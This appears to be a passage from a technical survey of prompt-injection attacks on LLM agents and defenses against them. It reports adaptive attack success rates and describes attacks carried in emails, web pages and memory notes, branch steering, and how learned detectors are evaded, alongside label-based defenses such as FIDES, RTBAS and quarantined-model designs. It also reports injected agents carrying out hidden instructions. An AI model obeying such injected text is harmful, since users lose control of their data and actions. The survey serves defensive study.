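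Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red and tested it on GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public contest, using scenarios and goals that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The contests differed too much to compare their percentages, but it's no longer safe to assume that people will find attacks that software misses. A defense tested only against the search methods of 2025 hasn't faced the strongest automated attacker.

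### Why a 2026 comparison found lower rates

A more recent comparison found much lower success rates for adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defenses on two small open models, using six adaptive attacks that see only the agent's behavior. The highest success rate against each defense, averaged across the seven defenses, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

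The most effective adaptive attack overall was a genetic search modeled on the one Nasr and colleagues used. Its success rates are in the last two columns:

| Defense | Qwen3 4B, average of five static attacks | Qwen3 4B, genetic search | Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
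| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| RETA (the new defense) | 2.9% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The genetic search used to test Meta SecAlign was too weak to show that the defense stops three-quarters of adaptive attacks. It succeeded only 57.5% of the time on Qwen with no defense, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time on two undefended models. For the adaptive tests, He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which at least one fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. The genetic search failed in 17 of them, so it was weaker than trying a few old templates and far from the worst case that the standard of proof requires.

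The attacking model probably explains most of the difference. He and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 4B with its refusals removed, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. The newer search also had a quarter as many queries, but that may matter less, since the older search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. The target models differed as well, so no single cause is certain.

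The increase from static to adaptive rates is also hard to interpret because He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on only the 40 vulnerable ones. Some of the increase must come from using easier targets. The weak attacker biases the result in the opposite direction, and there is no good way to tell which effect is bigger.

He and colleagues' own defense, RETA, trains the agent to reason before each tool call about whether anything it has read is trying to redirect it, and whether the call follows from the user's request. Checking against the request makes sense because it stays the same however many times an attacker rewords an email. RETA also requires varied training attacks. When He and colleagues simply added injections from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, that attacker had settled on two templates. The success rate of one unfamiliar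 family of attacks against the defended model then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA therefore also rewards the attacker for finding new strategies. The success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% to 20% during training with this reward, and rose from 20% to 25% during training without it. Because the two runs started at such different rates, the final difference of five percentage points is a better guide to the benefit than the 30-point fall.

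The genetic search beat RETA in 3 of the 40 cases on Qwen. In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. RETA is promising, but an attacker as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro might do much better against it.

### Whether raising the cost of an attack is enough

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they ask whether a defense can be broken at all rather than how hard it is to break. Real attackers have limited time and money, and the few harmful injections that Google found on public web pages were crude, so a defense that stops crude attacks prevents real harm. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited layer that can block unsophisticated attackers, but they don't count a defense as secure if a few days of rented computing can break it. A good cipher also depends on limits to the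 attacker's computing power, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can supply.

Their own data gives a rough idea of the cost. The table shows the median number of queries the search needed before its first success in a case:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 | 58 | 14 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 73.5 | 14 | 37 |
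| Prompt sandwiching | 14 | 38 | 17 | 37 |

The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, which may be why sandwiching appears to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack. Attacks on Gemini took one more query with spotlighting. Attacks on Llama took about two and a half times as many queries after Meta SecAlign's training, which is a real improvement but still only 37 queries. He and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen, where successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against Meta SecAlign, although a round means something different for each attack.

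The search could send 37 versions of an email to the same person and see the agent's full response to each. Few outsiders could do that, so attacking a stranger blindly is harder than the search's query counts suggest. But attackers don't need to practice on the victim. They can set up the same product themselves, develop an injection there and send it to thousands of people. The injection may work less well on someone with different emails and a different request, but the attacker only has to develop it once.

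Making attacks take more effort helps, but the increases measured here are too small to rely on where a single successful attack would be serious. They are more useful against opportunistic attackers, or where an attacker has to experiment on a live system whose operator notices repeated failures.

### What developers publish

The newest commercial models resist injection much better than the models in these studies, according to their developers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's updated August 2026 results, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time on Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness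 to indirect injection and 99.99% to direct injection. In both generations, injections that arrived through a tool succeeded more often than direct ones.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 covers adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The Gemini results above come from outside researchers and concern Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they are weak evidence about Gemini 4.

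Such percentages mean little without the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

$$
1 - (1-p)^n
$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance of success per attempt would have a 54% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, but real attempts aren't independent. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, controlling a computer. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success within 30 tries, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Some scenarios must be easy to attack and others very hard, which a single-attempt rate doesn't show. A developer would need to publish success rates for both single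 and repeated attempts for anyone to judge the risk from a persistent attacker.

Results also depend on the choice of attacker. Early versions of GPT-Red discovered attacks that use forged reasoning, like those Ye and colleagues studied. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement against a known attack may not carry over to other attacks, since the model that Edelman and colleagues trained against one kind of role imitation stayed vulnerable to another.

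## Labels that follow data through an agent

Even when an outsider's email fools the model, the program that runs the tools can still check each call if it tracks what the model had read before requesting it. Information-flow control does this with labels. The program attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the labels to everything derived from that data, and checks them against a rule before running a tool. An attacker can't get around the rule by rewording the email, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording.

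### Denning's lattice and Biba's integrity levels

The idea of attaching labels to data and controlling where it flows is fifty years old. Access controls could stop a user from opening a secret file, but most didn't stop a program with permission to read the file from copying its contents somewhere less secure. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave every file or variable a security class and specified which classes could flow into which others.

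Denning argued that when a program computes a value from two inputs, the result must have the least restrictive class into which both inputs may flow, called their join. For example, a value computed from someone's medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Classes that combine in this way form a lattice. If every operation obeys the flow rule, every sequence of operations does too, so a program can check the operations one at a time.

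Denning also showed that information can flow without being copied. Suppose b starts out nonzero and a program runs the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is still nonzero afterward, a reader of b knows that a is nonzero too, although the program never wrote to b. Denning called this an implicit flow. Implicit flows also occur in agents, since an email can cause a tool call that contains none of the email's words.

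Denning's examples were about secrecy. In a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, Kenneth Biba applied similar rules to integrity, which concerns who could have influenced the data. Biba's strict policy stops a trusted process from reading less trusted data. His low-water-mark policy lets the process read the data but then lowers the process to the data's level, because it "may be contaminated by the source" (Purdue University lecture slides). Under this policy, an agent that reads a web page would then be trusted no more than the page.

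### Two lattices for an agent

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The notation x ⊑ y means that data labeled x may flow to a place labeled y, and ⊔ is the join. Trusted data may flow anywhere, so T ⊑ U. It follows that T ⊔ U = U, which means a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result, so the join of two sets of readers, R₁ and R₂, is their intersection:

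$$
R_1 \sqcup R_2 = R_1 \cap R_2
$$

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. The reports' labels are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. A summary of both gets the join of these labels, {B, C}, so only Bob and Carol may read it. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive. The agent's program tracks both kinds of label together, so each piece of data has a pair such as (U, {B, C}).

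Someone has to assign the first labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that company mail servers already mark messages from outside, and that some office software stores a sensitivity level with each document. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, would label parts of an email separately, treating the subject and body as untrusted but perhaps trusting the sender field, which has a strict format. All of these researchers assume that the labels are correct, and the method can't protect an agent from text wrongly labeled as trusted.

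### The taint-tracking loop

Taint tracking is the part of the method that passes labels on. Costa and colleagues add it to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. The program labels the system message and the user's request as trusted and readable by anyone, unless the developer chooses otherwise.
2. Each tool labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field.
3. When the program adds a message to the context, it replaces the context's label with the join of that label and the message's.
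4. The program gives the model's output the label of the context that produced it.
5. Before running a tool call, the program checks the call's labels against the policy for that tool.
6. If the call passes, the program runs it. It labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the data the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.

After n messages, the context's label is therefore

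$$
\ell_{\text{context}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n
$$

In the fourth step, the program assumes that every part of the context affected the output, because it can't tell which parts did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes passing labels through a language model as an open problem, and treats combining all the input labels as the only safe approach for now.

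This pessimism also deals with an email that causes a call without supplying any of its words. In an ordinary program, a similar safeguard is to track a label for the program's current position, which becomes more restrictive inside a branch that depends on restricted data. *SPA* (2026) does this for agents that write out a plan with branches and loops. In the basic loop, the context's label does the same job, because the program applies it to the model's choice of tool as well as to the arguments. (The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, still allows some information to leak through which calls the agent makes.)

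The sixth step prevents an agent from laundering private data into public data. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages labeled as public. An agent could send private data to its own user, read it back as public, and then share it freely. This doesn't work if the private label stays with the stored message.

### The two policies

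Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name the two basic policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action applies to consequential tool calls, such as a payment. If ℓ_f is the integrity label on the decision to call tool f, and ℓ₁ to ℓ_k are the labels on the arguments that need to be trusted, the program allows the call only if

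$$
\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_k = T
$$

Permitted flow applies to calls that send data d to a set of recipients R. The program allows the call only if every recipient may read the data:

$$
R \subseteq \text{readers}(d)
$$

Permitted flow alone limits what a message can disclose and to whom, but it doesn't stop an injection from triggering the message. Trusted action alone lets the agent send private data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when no untrusted data could have influenced the decision, so the user presumably intended it. Costa and colleagues note that requiring both gives the strongest protection. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential calls but accept either policy for tools that send data out.

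### The Project X errand, label by label

Suppose the mailbox search finds two honest emails about Project X. A colleague wrote one to the user and copied in the manager, and a supplier wrote the other to the user alone. If the program treats all email bodies as untrusted, the labels are:

| Item | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| System message and user's request | T | Anyone |
| Model's request to search the mailbox | T | Anyone |
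| Colleague's email | U | User, colleague, manager |
| Supplier's email | U | User, supplier |
| Context after the search | U | User |
| Model's request to send the summary | U | User |

The search goes ahead because the context is still trusted at that point. The send fails the trusted-action policy, even though neither email contains an attack, because the model chose it after reading untrusted text. If the supplier's email did contain an instruction to forward private mail, the program would block that call for the same reason.

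Sending the summary to the manager also fails permitted flow, because the summary draws on both emails and the manager may read the colleague's but not the supplier's. If the search had found only the colleague's email, the manager would still be among the summary's permitted readers. An agent following the either-or rule of Kolluri and colleagues could then send the summary to the manager but not to an outsider. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary's content.

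A join can only leave a label unchanged or make it more restrictive, so restrictions build up as the agent works, which researchers call label creep. After the search, the agent can't pass the trusted-action check for the rest of the task, even for a step that has nothing to do with the emails. Each new document can also remove permitted readers from the label.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with a basic agent running GPT-4o. These are the shares of user tasks it completed without any attack:

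| Suite | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Travel escaped because the policy let many of its tools run in an untrusted context as long as they disclosed nothing private. In a separate test with attacks, 152 injections succeeded with the checks off and none with them on, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark scored wrongly. They had labeled as untrusted every type of field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the result is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right. It is little evidence of how well a developer would choose labels without knowing where the attacks will come from.

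### Keeping only the labels that matter

One way to reduce label creep is to hide untrusted results in variables that the planning model can't read. Another is to drop the labels of inputs that made no difference. In one example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives the population as about 8.4 million, an untrusted one gives it as around 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. The ordinary rule makes that answer untrusted, although the trusted result was enough to produce it.

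Their method first generates an answer y from the full context C. It then takes a smaller context C′, containing only the documents that a less restrictive label allows, and measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer from it. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. For an answer of n tokens,

$$
PP(y \mid C) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/n}
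$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. The method accepts the smaller context if

$$
PP(y \mid C') - PP(y \mid C) \leq \lambda
$$

The developer chooses the tolerance λ. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.8 with the full context, for a perplexity of 1.25. If the probability drops to 0.75 without the untrusted document, the perplexity is 1.33 and the method accepts the smaller context. If it drops to 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the untrusted label stays.

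The method then discards the original answer and generates a new one from the smaller context, which keeps it safe even if the estimate is wrong. If the untrusted document did matter, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document because the document wasn't in the context for the second run.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were about 16,000 possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right set of answers to the labeling problem 86% of the time with either model. When the researchers asked the models which documents had mattered, the smaller one was right 2% of the time and the larger one 13%.

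The results on news articles were weaker. The ordinary rule was too strict for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method corrected the label in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. With the smaller model, 23% of the answers whose labels the method relaxed had lost a label they needed, so the new answers could be missing information.

The test closest to a real agent had 40 short conversations with search tools. In 20 of them the trusted results were enough, and the method detected this in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The regenerated answers in these cases were about as close to the reference answers as the original answers were. These results are encouraging, but the conversations were handwritten and simpler than most agent tasks.

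Siddiqui and colleagues warn that an attacker can still make the method less useful by adding distracting untrusted text, which can prevent the system from relaxing the label. This blocks later steps without stealing anything. The method also can't help when the task depends on untrusted data. No one could write the Project X summary without the emails, so a correct estimate would leave the summary labeled untrusted.

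### RTBAS

Siddiqui and colleagues wait for an answer before deciding which labels to keep. RTBAS makes the estimate at every step of an agent's work, when the model is about to choose a tool or reply to the user. Its loop is:

1. A screener picks the parts of the context that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The program computes the join of their labels.
3. The program removes every part of the context whose label doesn't fit within that join.
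4. The model chooses its next action from what remains.
5. The program checks the action against the policy and asks the user to confirm it if the check fails.

Removing the other parts has the same purpose as regenerating the answer. If the screener wrongly marks an untrusted email as irrelevant, the model doesn't receive the email, so the mistake can't let an injection through. If the screener wrongly includes it, the user may get an unnecessary confirmation request.

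Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One asks a language model to judge which parts of the context matter. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributes to the output. For this second screener, the agent first drafts its next message. A small open model then processes the context and the draft to produce the scores, which go to a trained classifier. The classifier reached 81% accuracy on test data. Its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, so the agent results for this screener, also on AgentDojo, may somewhat overstate how well it works.

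With GPT-4o as the agent's model, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. One Workspace case fell outside the policy because the injection was in text labeled as the user's own. Compared with an undefended agent, user task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and 3% with attention. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention.

The agent did much worse than average in the Slack suite, completing only 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with attention. Many of those tasks involve reading an outside web page and acting on it. RTBAS correctly finds that the page matters, and the policy then blocks the action. The tests skipped blocked calls instead of asking a user to approve them, so the agent could complete more tasks with a real user who was willing to approve the calls.

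The screeners did less well when Zhong and colleagues checked whether the labels were correct. In 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights, they compared each tool call's label with the private data the call used. The judge produced exactly the right label 70% of the time and the attention screener 57%. Assuming that every call used all the private data was right 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener was hardly better by this measure. Both screeners still reduced needless confirmations, from 30% when the agent always asked to 16% with attention and 8% with the judge. On the Banking suite, either screener roughly doubled the agent's running time and cost.

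### NeuroTaint

*RTBAS* uses an estimate to decide what the model may see, as do Siddiqui and colleagues. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), estimates influence from an agent's log after the run. An investigator can use it to find which web page led to an email, but it doesn't stop the email from being sent.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the data that passed through tools and memory, including notes that the agent saved in one session and read in another. For each consequential call, it looks for signs that an untrusted source contributed:

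- It checks for a unique string that it had attached to the source, and for stretches of copied text.
- It compares the meaning of the source and the call, which can reveal a paraphrase. It also does this for smaller chunks of a long document.
- If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source.

The last check targets implicit flows, where a source changes what the agent does but leaves no trace in the call's text. A list of the sources that support an answer would miss these flows. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any answer.

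Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influenced a consequential call in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.928 out of 1, which combines the share of flows found with the share of alarms that were correct. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory later.

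They report an F1 score of only 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built. This baseline can't be a fair test of the conservative rule, under which any call made after the model reads untrusted data inherits the untrusted label. The loop described above follows that rule and should miss very few flows, at least within a session, but the baseline missed 92 real flows and raised no alarms at all on four of the frameworks. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score higher, at 0.667, because it would find every flow and half its alarms would be correct. NeuroTaint's real advantage over the conservative rule is that it raised few false alarms.

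### What an estimate gives up

The conservative rule gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on understanding the model. If the labels are right, an untrusted email can't cause a call that requires a trusted context, no matter how persuasive the email is. However, the rule also blocks many calls the email didn't influence.

Both Siddiqui and colleagues and *RTBAS* keep this guarantee even though their estimates can be wrong, because the final output comes only from data that its label covers. An attacker who fools the estimator can make the agent less useful but can't give untrusted text a trusted label. The methods lose some reliability and speed, because the agent may leave out an important email without telling the user and every step needs extra computation.

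The guarantee no longer holds if a program uses the estimate to relax the label on an output that the model has already produced from the full context. If a developer let NeuroTaint decide which calls to block, it would let through 6.5% of harmful flows at the rate in its own test. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios in advance, so an attacker who revised an injection to evade the detector might do much better. The meaning comparisons use fixed thresholds, and the final check relies on a language model whose stated confidence isn't a calibrated probability. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten learned detectors of this kind.

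*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring a passage's influence by making small changes to its embeddings and recording how much the probabilities of the model's outputs change. This is more informative than a label that treats every word in the context as equally influential, and a program could use it to intervene only when the influence is large enough to matter. Someone still has to decide how much influence is safe. For a payment or a private email, a small amount may be enough to cause harm, since an attacker only needs to change an account number or add one recipient.

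## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A program doesn't need to estimate how much an email influenced a tool call if the model that chose the call never read the email. In the Project X errand, the policy blocked the send because the model had read two untrusted emails before requesting it. If the program had kept those emails out of the model's context, the context would still have been trusted and the policy could have allowed the send. But some model has to read the emails to write the summary.

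### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The developer assumes that an attacker may take control of the quarantined model at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the models. The privileged model is what later papers call the planner, the part of an agent that decides the next model query or tool call.

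If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it as `VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
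5. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
6. The privileged model writes a reply that includes the name `VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but it can only write text. The privileged model can delete the mailbox but never receives the instruction. This protection depends on the controller never forwarding the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because that text could contain the same instruction. Willison allowed an exception for answers that a program can check, such as a category from a fixed list.

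Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It needs a lot of extra software, and one mistake in that software could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. It also can't protect users who paste an attacker's text into their own requests. And an attacker could use the summary the user reads to persuade them to copy encoded private data into a website.

An attacker can also change the data without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample plan that reads the messages in a team channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. Anyone who can post a false address in the channel can redirect the message, even though the planner chose the right tool and never read the post. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, finds that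 the plain pattern stops injected tool calls but not injected content in the values a plan uses. To catch the false address, the program also has to track where each variable's contents came from.

### The errand under three planners

Costa and colleagues compared planners by asking whether a model chose each tool call using only inputs from trusted sources. One of their tasks is close to the Project X errand: the agent summarizes three emails and sends the summary as a Slack message. Applied to the errand, their comparison looks like this:

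| Planner | What happens after the mailbox search | Send decided from trusted inputs only? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The emails enter the planner's context. The planner summarizes them and requests the send. | No |
| Variable-passing | The planner receives a variable name. It has to open the variable to write the summary, so the emails enter its context before it requests the send. | No |
| Variable-passing with a quarantined model | The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize the variable, receives the name of a new variable and puts that name in the body of the message. | Yes |

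If the user had only wanted the emails forwarded, variable passing would have been enough, because the planner could have put the variable's name in the message without reading its contents. A summary requires a model to read the text, so this task also needs the quarantined model.

With the quarantined model, the outsider's instruction to forward private mail never reaches the planner. The manager's address must also come from a trusted source, such as the user's request or a company directory. The outsider can still influence the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return an empty one. A stricter policy could also require a trusted message body, but then the agent could never send a summary of untrusted emails.

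### What FIDES hides

A planner that receives only variable names can't react to anything it finds, even in trusted data. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, therefore hides data selectively. Let ℓ be the label on a piece of data and ℓ_context the label on the planner's context. FIDES shows the data to the planner if

$$
\ell \sqsubseteq \ell_{\text{context}}
$$

and otherwise stores it in a variable. In other words, it hides data only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

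FIDES applies this test to each part of a tool's result. If an email's date and sender are trusted but its subject and body are not, the planner receives the date and sender, with variable names in place of the subject and body. Once the context is untrusted, hiding more untrusted data serves no purpose unless that data has tighter limits on who may read it.

When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program replaces the name with the stored data just before checking the policy. The data keeps its own label, so the different parts of one call can have different labels. With the same two emails as before, the send now has these labels:

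| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send an email | T | Anyone |
| Manager's address | T | Anyone |
| Summary | U | User |

Under the basic planner, the decision to send the message, its recipient and its body were all untrusted. With FIDES, a policy can require the decision and recipient to be trusted while accepting an untrusted body. The manager still isn't among the summary's permitted readers, but the either-or rule allows the call because the decision to send it is trusted.

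The planner can also open a variable in full. The planner's context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later calls. Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden data.

### When the next step depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and a final reply can complete it whatever the data contains. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is in state d. The task is data independent if

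$$
\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing
$$

which means that at least one sequence works in every state. Otherwise, the task is data dependent. For this purpose, a variable name can stand in for contents the planner doesn't know. The Project X errand is data independent because the agent can always search the mailbox, have the quarantined model summarize the results and send the summary to the manager.

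One data-dependent task is to read three emails, check whether any contains a meeting request, and create a calendar event if one does. The planner can't decide whether to create the event until the emails have been checked. If it reads them itself, any instructions hidden in them enter its context too.

FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model for an answer of a particular type:

1. The planner reads the emails into a variable.
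2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and requires a yes or no.
3. It opens the variable that holds this answer, so only the yes or no enters its context.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to put the meeting's details into the format that the calendar tool expects. The details stay in a variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

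Constrained decoding does this by letting the model generate only tokens that fit the required format. Even if an attacker takes over the quarantined model, the model can't return a sentence where the program requires a yes or no. *SPA* also restricts its quarantined model's replies to a format chosen in advance.

FIDES records the type of an answer as part of its label, so a label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. Types that can carry less information rank lower:

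$$
\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}
$$

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, or three bits for eight options. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow a consequential call after the planner has read an untrusted yes or no, but block it after the planner has read untrusted free text. Deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement. The planner still relies on an untrusted input, but a single yes or no is very unlikely to contain a prompt injection.

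The label describes the type of answer but doesn't count how many the planner has read. Combining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, even though two answers together can carry two bits. A policy based on type alone therefore doesn't limit the total influence of the answers to a long series of questions.

A small answer can also do harm if the attacker controls it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack called branch steering, in which false information makes an agent take a branch of its plan that is allowed but wrong in the circumstances. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the quarantined model chooses between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker who controls that choice needs fewer than two bits to make the planner forward an email. The damage depends on what else the attacker can influence, especially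 the recipient, so a developer has to consider what each option would do as well as how many there are.

### Results on AgentDojo

How much hiding data helps depends on the tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand:

| Suite | Data independent, variables are enough | Data independent, quarantined model needed | Data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
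| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

They then tested FIDES, a basic planner, and a variable-passing planner that could neither open variables nor query a quarantined model. The attack used a fixed template that named the tools the agent should call. These are the numbers of successful injections with GPT-4o, again without the cases that the benchmark scored wrongly:

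| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

When the policy checks are off, FIDES can still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. Hiding the data prevented most attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. The basic planner also had no successful injections with the checks on, so the advantage of FIDES in this test is that it can complete more tasks under the same protection.

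The zeros cover only attacks that the policy was meant to prevent. For example, Costa and colleagues removed an injection that made the agent recommend a particular place in its reply to the user, because it didn't change the agent's tool calls or leak private data. That injection could still mislead the user.

With the checks on and no attacks, the planners completed these shares of the user tasks:

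| Suite | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the suites | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, which reasons before answering. It did worse than the basic planner on Travel tasks because the policy seldom blocked the basic planner there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With o1, FIDES trailed by only 7 points on those tasks.

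Turning the checks off separates the tasks lost to working with variables from those lost to blocked calls. FIDES's task completion rate was then 6.3 percentage points below the basic planner's with o1, and 23.7 points below with GPT-4o. The gap between the two models suggests that much of the loss depends on how well a model uses variables, and both of these models are old. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made calls it didn't need. In one case, it listed all the Slack channels even though the user had already named the right one, and this made its context untrusted.

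A better model can't fix every failure. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment or account change the user wanted. FIDES is working as intended in these cases, because the file could contain an attacker's instructions.

The benchmark can also give a planner credit for a guess. Every Travel task requires reading untrusted text, but the variable-passing planner still completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and the checks off, and 2% with o1. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes guessed which hotel to recommend without seeing any reviews, and that some of the benchmark's scoring was incomplete. In a banking task, FIDES had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one payment was large, without reading the hidden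 description. The benchmark counted this as a success, though a user might disagree.

These experiments didn't test typed answers, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated. They considered it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The case for typed answers is therefore based on the limit they place on information, and no measured attack results support it.

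### How much a plan may depend on results

Other systems also separate the planner from untrusted text, but they differ in what the planner may learn during a task. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the strictest. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the privileged model writes a complete plan from the user's request in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the quarantined model when it needs information from untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues note that the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

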